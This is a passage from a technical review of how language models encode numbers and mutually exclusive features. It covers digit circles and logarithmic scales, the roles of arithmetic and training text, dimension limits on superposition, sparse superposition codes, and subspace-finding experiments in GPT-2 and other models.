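Other researchers have concluded that models place numbers on a scale that compresses large values. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) compares this with the logarithmic number line that psychologists have proposed for people, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, measured the distances between the activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama and Mistral models. In the best layers of Llama, differences between the numbers' logarithms accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves accounted for 14% to 32%. The same held for durations and lengths. Cacioli adds that a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over a short range, which may be why linear probes worked for other researchers.

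The choice of numbers makes this weak evidence against a periodic code. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in zero, so a circle of period 10 places those 16 at the same point. The test mostly detects differences in overall size. Cacioli found that size explained far more than the number of digits did, but the digit circles represent the values of the digits, not how many there are. A model could have both a compressed scale for size and small circles that identify the exact number.

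It is also unclear whether models use the compressed scale. Moving activations along this scale in early layers, where the spacing was least logarithmic, affected comparisons of size. In later layers, where the spacing was most logarithmic, it had hardly more effect than moving them in a random direction. Both models also had logarithmic spacing for durations and lengths but could only guess which of two durations or lengths was greater.

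### Exclusion and limited space

Periodic codes pack 1,000 exclusive values efficiently, but models may have learned them for other reasons. The circles could help with arithmetic, or they could reflect how people use numbers in text.

The need to save dimensions leaves much about these codes unexplained. It favours several small codes, but remainders after division by 7, 11 and 13 would work nearly as well as decimal digits. The fact that a number has only one value at a time doesn't explain why 7 is next to 8 on the circle. A model with thousands of dimensions also has little need to save space on a single digit, since ten values need at most ten dimensions. Yet *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that the digits are arranged in a circle in deeper layers of Gemma, a model that has one token per digit.

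Prieto and colleagues introduced their distinction between presence-coding and value-coding to explain circles that appear without correlations in the data. If a network's calculations require cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), the network can encode both so that a linear map can read them, and plotting one against the other produces a circle. This circle exists because the calculations require those quantities, and it would appear even if every feature had its own dimension.

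They tested this on a small network that added two numbers from 0 to 112 and gave the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Each pair of numbers appeared only once in the data, so no two numbers occurred together unusually often. The network learned a 100-dimensional vector for each number, and they identified the directions that carried the relevant sines and cosines.

| Dimensions kept in the number vectors | Accuracy |
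|---|---|
| All | 100% |
| Only the sine and cosine directions | 93.99% |
| Everything except those directions | 3.11% |

Guessing would be right 0.9% of the time. The sine and cosine directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions, but the network relied on them almost completely. Lack of space can't explain why it used so few dimensions, because it had plenty of room for another code: 57 dimensions are enough to store 113 exclusive values as antipodal pairs. Strong weight decay may have contributed to the others going unused.

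The experiment shows that a task can produce circles even without text or a shortage of dimensions, but it doesn't show that this happened in language models. Finding one kind of code also doesn't rule out the other, because the two can coincide. A read-out can identify each point on a circle by which score is largest, and a linear map can return the point's sine and cosine.

Packing may still determine how many circles a network needs. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that O(log n) random frequencies are enough to give the right answer a reasonable margin over the others, because numbers close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. The number of dimensions needed to keep n exclusive values apart at a fixed margin also grows with log n.

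### What arithmetic requires

Circles turn addition into rotation. On a circle of period 10, the number 37 lies at 252° and 25 at 180°. Their sum is 432°, which is one full turn plus 72°, the position of 2, so the answer ends in 2. On a circle of period 100, the angles add up to 223.2°, the position of 62. Each circle solves its own small problem, and no carry has to pass between them. A network can add the angles by multiplying and adding the stored values, because

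cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that language models add in this way. In GPT-J, attention heads copy the helices of both numbers to the last token. A few MLP layers then produce a helix for the sum, which later layers turn into the answer. Replacing one number's helix with another's changes the sum, but this is only partial evidence for their account, because replacing any code that identifies the number would have the same effect.

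*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from calendar questions, such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only then converts 14 to February, even though it places the months on a circle and could find the answer by turning that circle halfway round. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the problem "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

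The circles for these sums have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, rather than 12 for months or 7 for weekdays. In layer 18, 28 neurons do the addition for plain numbers, months, weekdays and hours, in separate groups that each calculate the sum for one period. This is direct evidence that the model calculates with the circles as well as storing numbers on them. However, to change the answer by moving the activations around the circles, the researchers had to make the circles ten times as large as normal, so other parts of the activations probably matter too.

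When the researchers copied the activations from a question about months into an addition problem, the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14. A periodic code would cause this kind of error, because the two numbers share the same point on every circle whose period divides 100. Answering questions about months never requires the hundreds digit, so the model may not have calculated it.

The month circle seems to play no part in the addition. It is present at the word "August", but the answer appears on it only several layers after the model has calculated the sum. This fits the earlier finding that moving a weekday around its circle barely changed the hour the same model predicted. A well-formed circle therefore does not by itself show that a model calculates with it.

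Training can strengthen the number circles. Todd and colleagues found that fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B had sharper circles in layer 18, at periods the original model already used.

### What text produces on its own

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated two findings that earlier studies had often treated as one. The first is a spike, which means that number embeddings vary strongly with a certain period. The second is that a linear classifier can recover a number's remainder, when divided by that period, from its embedding. For period 10, the remainder is the last digit.

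The researchers found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every text-trained system they examined, including simple word embeddings. The spikes appeared even when they replaced each number's embedding with a single value, the number's frequency in the text. Round numbers are common in writing, so this frequency rises and falls with a period of ten. But a classifier can't recover the last digit from the frequency alone.

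A spike can exist without a readable remainder. Suppose a network stores a number on one axis as A times its last digit plus B times the number formed by its other digits. The size of the spike depends only on A. Numbers with the same last digit lie close together when B is small, so a classifier can identify them, but they are spread out among all the others when B is large. An LSTM, an older kind of language model, had a larger spike at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, but its remainders were unreadable.

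This weakens the evidence from the frequencies that Štefánik and colleagues found in all eight models, since models could share spikes just because they learned from similar text. The sine-wave probes' success on new numbers is stronger evidence, because the probes had to identify each number exactly.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with 300 million parameters on altered versions of the same text to find out which aspects of text make the last digit readable. The score in the table is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect classifier.

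| Training text | Score for reading the last digit |
|---|---|
| Original | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers in each sequence | 77.2 |
| At most one number in each sequence | 45.0 |
| Only two tokens of context | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

The spikes were nearly the same in all these models. The model given at most one number at a time could not have learned from sums, yet its embeddings still contained much information about the last digit, so part of the code must come from the words around numbers. The score was higher with eight numbers, so relations between numbers also help, although these could include lists, dates and prices as well as arithmetic.

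Random replacement left the numbers just as mutually exclusive and the network just as large, but the last digit could no longer be read. This counts against the idea that exclusivity and limited space are enough to produce the code. The test is imperfect because a random number doesn't help the model predict the rest of the text, so keeping the numbers distinct would have done little to reduce its training loss.

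Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the problems had numbers of up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits each, the embeddings developed clear codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. When each number and its sum fitted into a single token, the embeddings differed from one run to the next and remainders couldn't be read from them. The network has to calculate remainders in the longer problems, because each token of the answer is a sum that starts again from 0 after 999, but it never has to in the shorter ones. Ordinary addition therefore doesn't force a network to use decimal circles.

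The codes also depend on the number base. Training on addition in base 15 produced codes for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary frequencies and remainders could not be read out. According to the researchers, a network can split the problem into two smaller ones in base 10 or 15, because each is a product of two different primes, but not in base 16, because 16 is a power of 2.

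### Experiments that separate the explanations

The three explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experiment changes the space available, the text or the calculations.

| Experiment | If exclusion and limited space cause the circles | If arithmetic causes them | If text causes them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition with ample dimensions and no text | no need for circles | circles | no circles | circles |
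| Text with at most one number per sequence | no change | no code for remainders | a weaker code | a weaker code |
| Addition in base 15 without text | no preferred periods | periods 3, 5 and 15 | no periods | periods 3, 5 and 15 |
| Text with identification numbers that nobody adds | small codes in arbitrary order | no circles | order follows the surrounding words | unknown |

Predictions based only on mutual exclusion and limited space are wrong in the first three experiments. Arithmetic and text can each produce part of the code alone, so the circles in a language model probably have both causes. It is hard to estimate how much each contributes, because ordinary text contains sums as well as dates, prices and page numbers.

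The last experiment would be the fairest test of exclusion, because the model would have to tell the tokens apart but would have no reason to order or add them. A researcher could add 1,000 new tokens to the vocabulary as names for unrelated people or objects. If the model stored these names as combinations of a few small codes, and used fewer such codes when it had more dimensions, limited space would be the likely cause. If it gave each name a direction unrelated to the others, the form of the circles for numbers would come from arithmetic and text.

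## When several values are present at once

All the codes described so far depend on a quantity having one value at a time. If two or more values are represented in the same few dimensions at once, their vectors add up, and the sum can look like no value at all or like one that is absent.

### Sums that vanish or mislead

Suppose a network stores three values in a plane, with directions 120° apart. If all three are present at equal strength, their vectors add up to zero, so the activations are the same as if none were present. If only values 1 and 2 are present, each at strength 1, a ReLU readout along the same directions gives ½ for each and 0 for value 3.

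When values are arranged in a circle, a mix of two can give a wrong answer instead. With ten digits around the circle, an equal mix of 3 and 5 points at 4. If each digit's vector wᵢ has length 1, the average (w₃ + w₅)/2 gives 4 a score of 0.81, while 3 and 5 each score 0.65. The average of 2 and 6 also points at 4, and the average of 3 and 8, which are opposite, is zero. These averages are shorter than a normal digit vector, but a read-out that chooses the largest score ignores length.

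Adding faster waves, as in the curves for character counts, makes the mixture easier to read. The table shows the scores for the same mix of 3 and 5 when the code gives equal weight to the first few waves around the circle and every digit's vector has length 1.

| Waves | Dimensions | Score of 3 and of 5 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
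| 4 | 8 | 0.38 | 0 |

With three waves, 3 and 5 narrowly outscore 4, and with four the false signal for 4 disappears.

Two waves already contain enough information to identify the mixture, although the tied read-out still picks 4. With θ as the position on the circle, consider the function

(1 − cos(θ − θ₃))(1 − cos(θ − θ₅))

The product expands to a constant plus a combination of the first two waves, so a linear map can calculate its average over the digits in the mix. The product is zero at 3 and 5 and positive at every other digit, so its average is zero only if the mix contains no digits other than 3 and 5. But the network would need a separate test like this for each of the 45 pairs of digits. The same argument shows that 2K dimensions are enough to identify an average of up to K values, if there is no noise.

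### How mixtures arise

Attention is the most obvious source of mixtures, because it averages over tokens. A head that attends equally to a 3 and a 5 and copies their digit vectors produces the average above. Even with 70% of the attention on 3 and 30% on 5, the result on a single circle is slightly nearer to 4 than to 3.

A model might also write a mixture of two values because it is uncertain which is correct. This does little harm to a character count, but a digit that must be 3 or 5 would be wrongly read as 4.

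Two numbers can also collide if a network writes both to the same subspace, as might happen at the last token of a sum. On a circle of ten digits,

wₐ + w_b = 2 cos(18°(a − b)) × (the unit vector at 18°(a + b))

so the direction of the total depends on a + b, apart from a possible half-turn. This could help with addition. But the total is the same whichever number came first, so the network couldn't use it to tell 5 − 3 from 3 − 5.

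Huang and Hahn found mixtures of values in GPT-2 Small. One 64-dimensional subspace after the model's fifth layer mostly holds the previous token. To see what a vector in it represents, they searched about 1.2 million stored activations for similar ones, usually requiring a cosine of at least 0.85. For the vector after the words "copyrighted work", they had to lower the threshold to 0.7 to find enough matches. Some matches followed "work" and others followed "copyright", so the subspace seemed to hold both words. The lower threshold fits this interpretation, since an equal mix of two perpendicular vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them.

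Researchers can also create mixtures by accident when they edit activations. In an example from Huang and Hahn, a token follows "John", and an edit switches on the feature for "the previous token is Mary". The feature for John stays active, so the edited vector represents both names. An edit that replaces an exclusive value has to remove the old value as well as add the new one.

### Giving each quantity its own subspace

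Most tokens have several properties at once. Suppose there are K independent quantities, each with n exclusive values, so K of the N = Kn features are always present. The three digits of a number are a small example, with K = 3 and n = 10.

A network can give each quantity its own subspace, at right angles to the others. Values of different quantities then have no overlap, and each read-out works as if its quantity were the only one. Representing K quantities this way takes K times as many dimensions as representing one. Three quantities with 1,000 values each need six dimensions if the values of each are placed on a circle, 39 if their directions are at least 60° apart, or 1,500 if they are arranged in antipodal pairs.

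The alternative is to let all 3,000 directions overlap. Each score then contains interference from the other two quantities as well as from values of its own quantity. If no overlap is larger than μ in size, a value that is present scores at least 1 − (K − 1)μ, and an absent one scores at most Kμ. A threshold can separate them if

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

For K = 3, the overlaps must be below 0.2. Random signs achieve this for 3,000 directions in about 800 dimensions, twenty times the 39 dimensions above.

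### What the read-out costs

The number of dimensions needed depends heavily on how the features are read out. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) distinguish between storing features as a sum of directions and being able to read each one with a single dot product. They ask how many dimensions are needed to make this possible for every set of K features out of N.

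The argument with overlaps gives an upper limit. Random directions with overlaps below μ need on the order of log N/μ² dimensions, and μ has to shrink as 1/K, so the total is of order K² log N. Garg and colleagues prove that no choice of directions can do much better. At least on the order of

(K²/log K) log(N/K)

dimensions are necessary, even if the reading directions differ from the storage directions. The limit also covers on-or-off features read with a bias and a ReLU, provided K is below √N.

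The proof starts with a table of the dot products of every reading direction with every storage direction. The directions have m dimensions, so the table's rank is at most m. Noga Alon showed that a table with ones on the diagonal and small numbers everywhere else must have a high rank. If m is too small, every large enough set of features therefore contains a pair with a dot product above 1/K in size. Pál Turán's theorem about graphs then implies that some feature has dot products this large with at least 2K others. At least K of these have the same sign, so if those K features are present together, their interference with the first feature adds up to as much as a real signal.

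A read-out that searches for feature strengths that together reproduce the activations needs far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, chooses the strengths whose absolute values have the smallest sum. With suitable directions, this exactly recovers every set of K features out of N in on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions. But it requires solving an optimisation problem, which a single layer of a network can't do in one step.

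Exclusive groups avoid the quadratic growth in dimensions without such a search. The proof requires K interfering features that can all be present together, but with exclusive groups, those features might include several values of the same digit, which can't be present together. Giving each group its own subspace takes advantage of this. The total number of dimensions then grows only in proportion to K, and an ordinary ReLU with a bias can read each value.

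The quadratic cost also comes from rare, unlucky combinations. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, study random directions when the K active features are also chosen at random. Some of their overlaps are positive and others negative, so the interference grows with √K rather than K. For large K, the number of dimensions at which thresholds begin to read every feature correctly is about

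K (√(2 ln K) + √(2 ln(N − K)))²

An adversary who knows the directions can instead choose features whose interference adds up, which raises the number of dimensions needed back to order K² log N. Shi and colleagues note more generally that limits that seem to conflict often assume different read-outs, feature distributions or permitted errors.

The table compares the approaches for quantities that can each take 1,000 values. The search column uses the approximation 2K ln(N/K), which Li and colleagues quote for typical inputs without noise. This approximation and the thresholds for typical inputs are only rough guides when K is 3.

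| Quantities | Separate subspaces, 60° between values | Search for the smallest strengths, typical inputs | Random directions and thresholds, typical inputs | Random directions and thresholds, every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 39 | 41 | 90 | 800 |
| 10 | 130 | 138 | 410 | 13,300 |
| 100 | 1,300 | 1,380 | 6,100 | 1.8 million |

Separate subspaces with a simple read-out need about as many dimensions as random directions with the search. The last column shows how many dimensions the overlap argument guarantees are enough. For ten or more quantities, this is more than giving every value its own axis would take.

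A later layer may also need combinations, such as whether the tens digit is 4 and the units digit is 2. If neurons must detect every such pair directly from random overlapping directions, Li and colleagues triple the first square root in their formula. For three quantities, this raises the requirement from about 90 to about 210 dimensions. With separate subspaces, a neuron that adds the scores for two values gets 2 when both are present and at most 1.5 otherwise, so 39 dimensions are still enough.

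### The best possible margin

Bangachev and colleagues ask how large a margin is possible if the network can choose any vector of length 1 for each set of K features, rather than adding up K directions. With a threshold of zero, the best margin for large K is about 1/(2√K), and a margin of this order takes on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions. This result closes a gap of log K between the earlier upper and lower limits.

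Sums of vectors from separate subspaces come close to this margin. After the sum is scaled to length 1, the vector for each of the K quantities has length 1/√K. If every value has its own axis, correct values score 1/√K and the others score zero, so a threshold halfway between them gives a margin of 1/(2√K). If the values of each quantity are 60° apart instead, the margin is half as large. For three quantities, the two margins are about 0.29 and 0.14.

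If any positive margin is acceptable, 2K + 1 dimensions are enough to represent K features at once. But for three features out of 3,000, the margin that Bangachev and colleagues guarantee in seven dimensions is only about 10⁻²³. A network would also have to find a suitable vector for each of a billion combinations, whereas summing one vector per feature requires only 3,000 directions.

### Sparse superposition codes

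Communications engineers use sums with exactly one active entry per group to send messages over noisy channels. In *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*, Barron and Joseph (2010) divide a list of random vectors into K sections of n vectors each. The sender picks one vector from each section and transmits their sum, and the receiver gets this sum with Gaussian noise added to every entry. Working out which vectors were sent is the same problem as reading K quantities, each with n mutually exclusive values, from noisy activations.

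Choosing one vector from each of K groups of n carries K log₂ n bits. For K = 3 and n = 1,000, that is 29.9 bits, or a billion messages. If any three of the 3,000 vectors could be active, there would be about 4.5 billion messages, or 32.1 bits. The one-per-group constraint therefore reduces the information to store by only about two bits. Its main benefit is a simpler code and read-out.

Claude Shannon's theory of communication limits how many bits each activation can carry reliably. If P is the average squared size of the signal in each activation and σ² is the variance of the noise, the limit, called the capacity, is

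C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

Barron and Joseph prove that their codes work at every rate below C. Their receiver uses least squares, choosing the combination whose sum is closest to what it received. The probability that it gets more than a small fraction of the sections wrong falls exponentially as the code grows. A second, error-correcting code can repair the remaining mistakes. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) proves a similar result for vectors whose entries are drawn from a binomial distribution instead of a Gaussian one.

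With P/σ² = 3, the capacity is one bit per activation, so three quantities with 1,000 values each need at least 30 dimensions for reliable storage. The theorem is about codes with many sections, and short codes do worse. Barron and Joseph quote an approximation for the best code of a given length, which puts the requirement at about 42 dimensions for an error rate of 1%.

Least squares would have to compare a billion combinations. In *Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise* (2010), Barron and Joseph therefore describe a faster receiver that works in steps. It accepts the vectors with high enough dot products, subtracts them from the received signal and repeats the process on the remainder. If every section has the same strength, the simplest versions work only up to a rate of

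½ P/(P + σ²)

measured in natural units, or 1.44 times that number in bits. With P/σ² = 3, this is 0.54 bits per activation, which corresponds to about 55 dimensions for the three quantities. Even without noise, the rate can't exceed 0.72 bits, because the sections that the receiver hasn't yet identified act as noise for the others. Giving the sections unequal strengths lets the receiver start with the strongest and come closer to capacity.

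Three separate 13-dimensional subspaces keep the error rate below 1% if P/σ² is about 6. At that ratio, the best possible code would need roughly 28 dimensions instead of 39. Letting the quantities share dimensions could therefore save at most about a quarter of the dimensions in this example, but the network would then have to replace 3,000 simple scores with a much harder joint decision.

### Looking for separate subspaces in trained models

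Huang and Hahn expect trained networks to keep independent groups of exclusive features in separate subspaces, as their toy model with two groups did. In a variation on that model, each group was absent 75% of the time, so the two were rarely present together, and their directions began to overlap. Groups also overlapped when the network had too few dimensions. In a model with two groups of five features and two groups of fifteen, all four groups stayed separate in 12 dimensions, but the two larger groups shared dimensions when there were only 10, and the variance lost by the network rose from 6.6% to 16.6%.

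They developed a method called neighbor distance minimization to find such subspaces in a language model, where the true features are unknown. It rotates the activations, divides the rotated coordinates into blocks, and adjusts the rotation so that, within each block, every activation is as close as possible to its nearest neighbor.

A three-dimensional example shows why this can work. Suppose one quantity has three values with directions in the horizontal plane, and another has two values along the vertical axis. Projected onto the horizontal plane, all the activations lie on three lines, so each has close neighbours. Projected onto a vertical plane, they spread out, because any value of one quantity can occur with any value of the other. Minimising the distances between neighbours therefore favours the split that separates the quantities. During training, the method also estimates how much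 information each pair of blocks shares, and merges pairs that share too much.

In the toy models, the method recovered the groups exactly or almost exactly. For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used five tests based on earlier research into how the model handles particular tasks. One test used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should continue with a number above 32. They ran the model on the same sentence with 01 in place of 32, then copied one subspace at a time from that run into the original run. Copying one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the total probability of valid answers by 30 percentage points. Copying any of the other twelve lowered it by no more than about five points.

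They summarised each test with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has nearly all the effect. They considered values above 0.6 satisfactory.

| How the researchers chose the subspaces | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Neighbor distance minimization | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse-autoencoder features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, better of two orders | 0.38 |
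| Random rotation | 0.21 |

The score of 0.71 is somewhat optimistic, because the researchers tried 24 combinations of settings and chose the one that did best on these same tests. The others scored between 0.52 and 0.71. The researchers also chose the best of several versions of the sparse-autoencoder method, which makes the comparison with that method fairer.

The researchers gave two larger models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, texts that contradict what the models had learned, such as a statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked to complete a second sentence about Planck's prize, Qwen followed the text about 60% of the time. Replacing the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those for an invented name made Qwen follow the text every time, so this subspace seems to help retrieve learned facts. A different subspace affected only the use of the text.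 The researchers don't know the full mechanism behind either answer, so each subspace might carry a supporting signal rather than the fact itself.

The results are good evidence that different kinds of information can occupy different subspaces, but weaker evidence that this happens because the features within each kind are mutually exclusive. The method's rotation forces all subspaces to be at right angles, so it can't test whether they would otherwise overlap slightly. The method also looks for subspaces that share little information, and Huang and Hahn note that this goal makes sense even if the features don't form exclusive groups.

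The subspaces are also much larger than a packed code for digits would be. The smallest blocks had 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and at least 64 in the larger models, so the method couldn't have isolated a digit circle. The subspace that mattered for representing years also held ordinary words from earlier in the text that the model might repeat.

The previous-token subspace in GPT-2 is the case that most suggests packing. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and only one of them can come immediately before a given position. If 64 dimensions can identify any of them, about 50,000 mutually exclusive values must share those dimensions. But Huang and Hahn examined individual examples and didn't measure how many tokens the subspace can distinguish or the angles between the tokens' directions.
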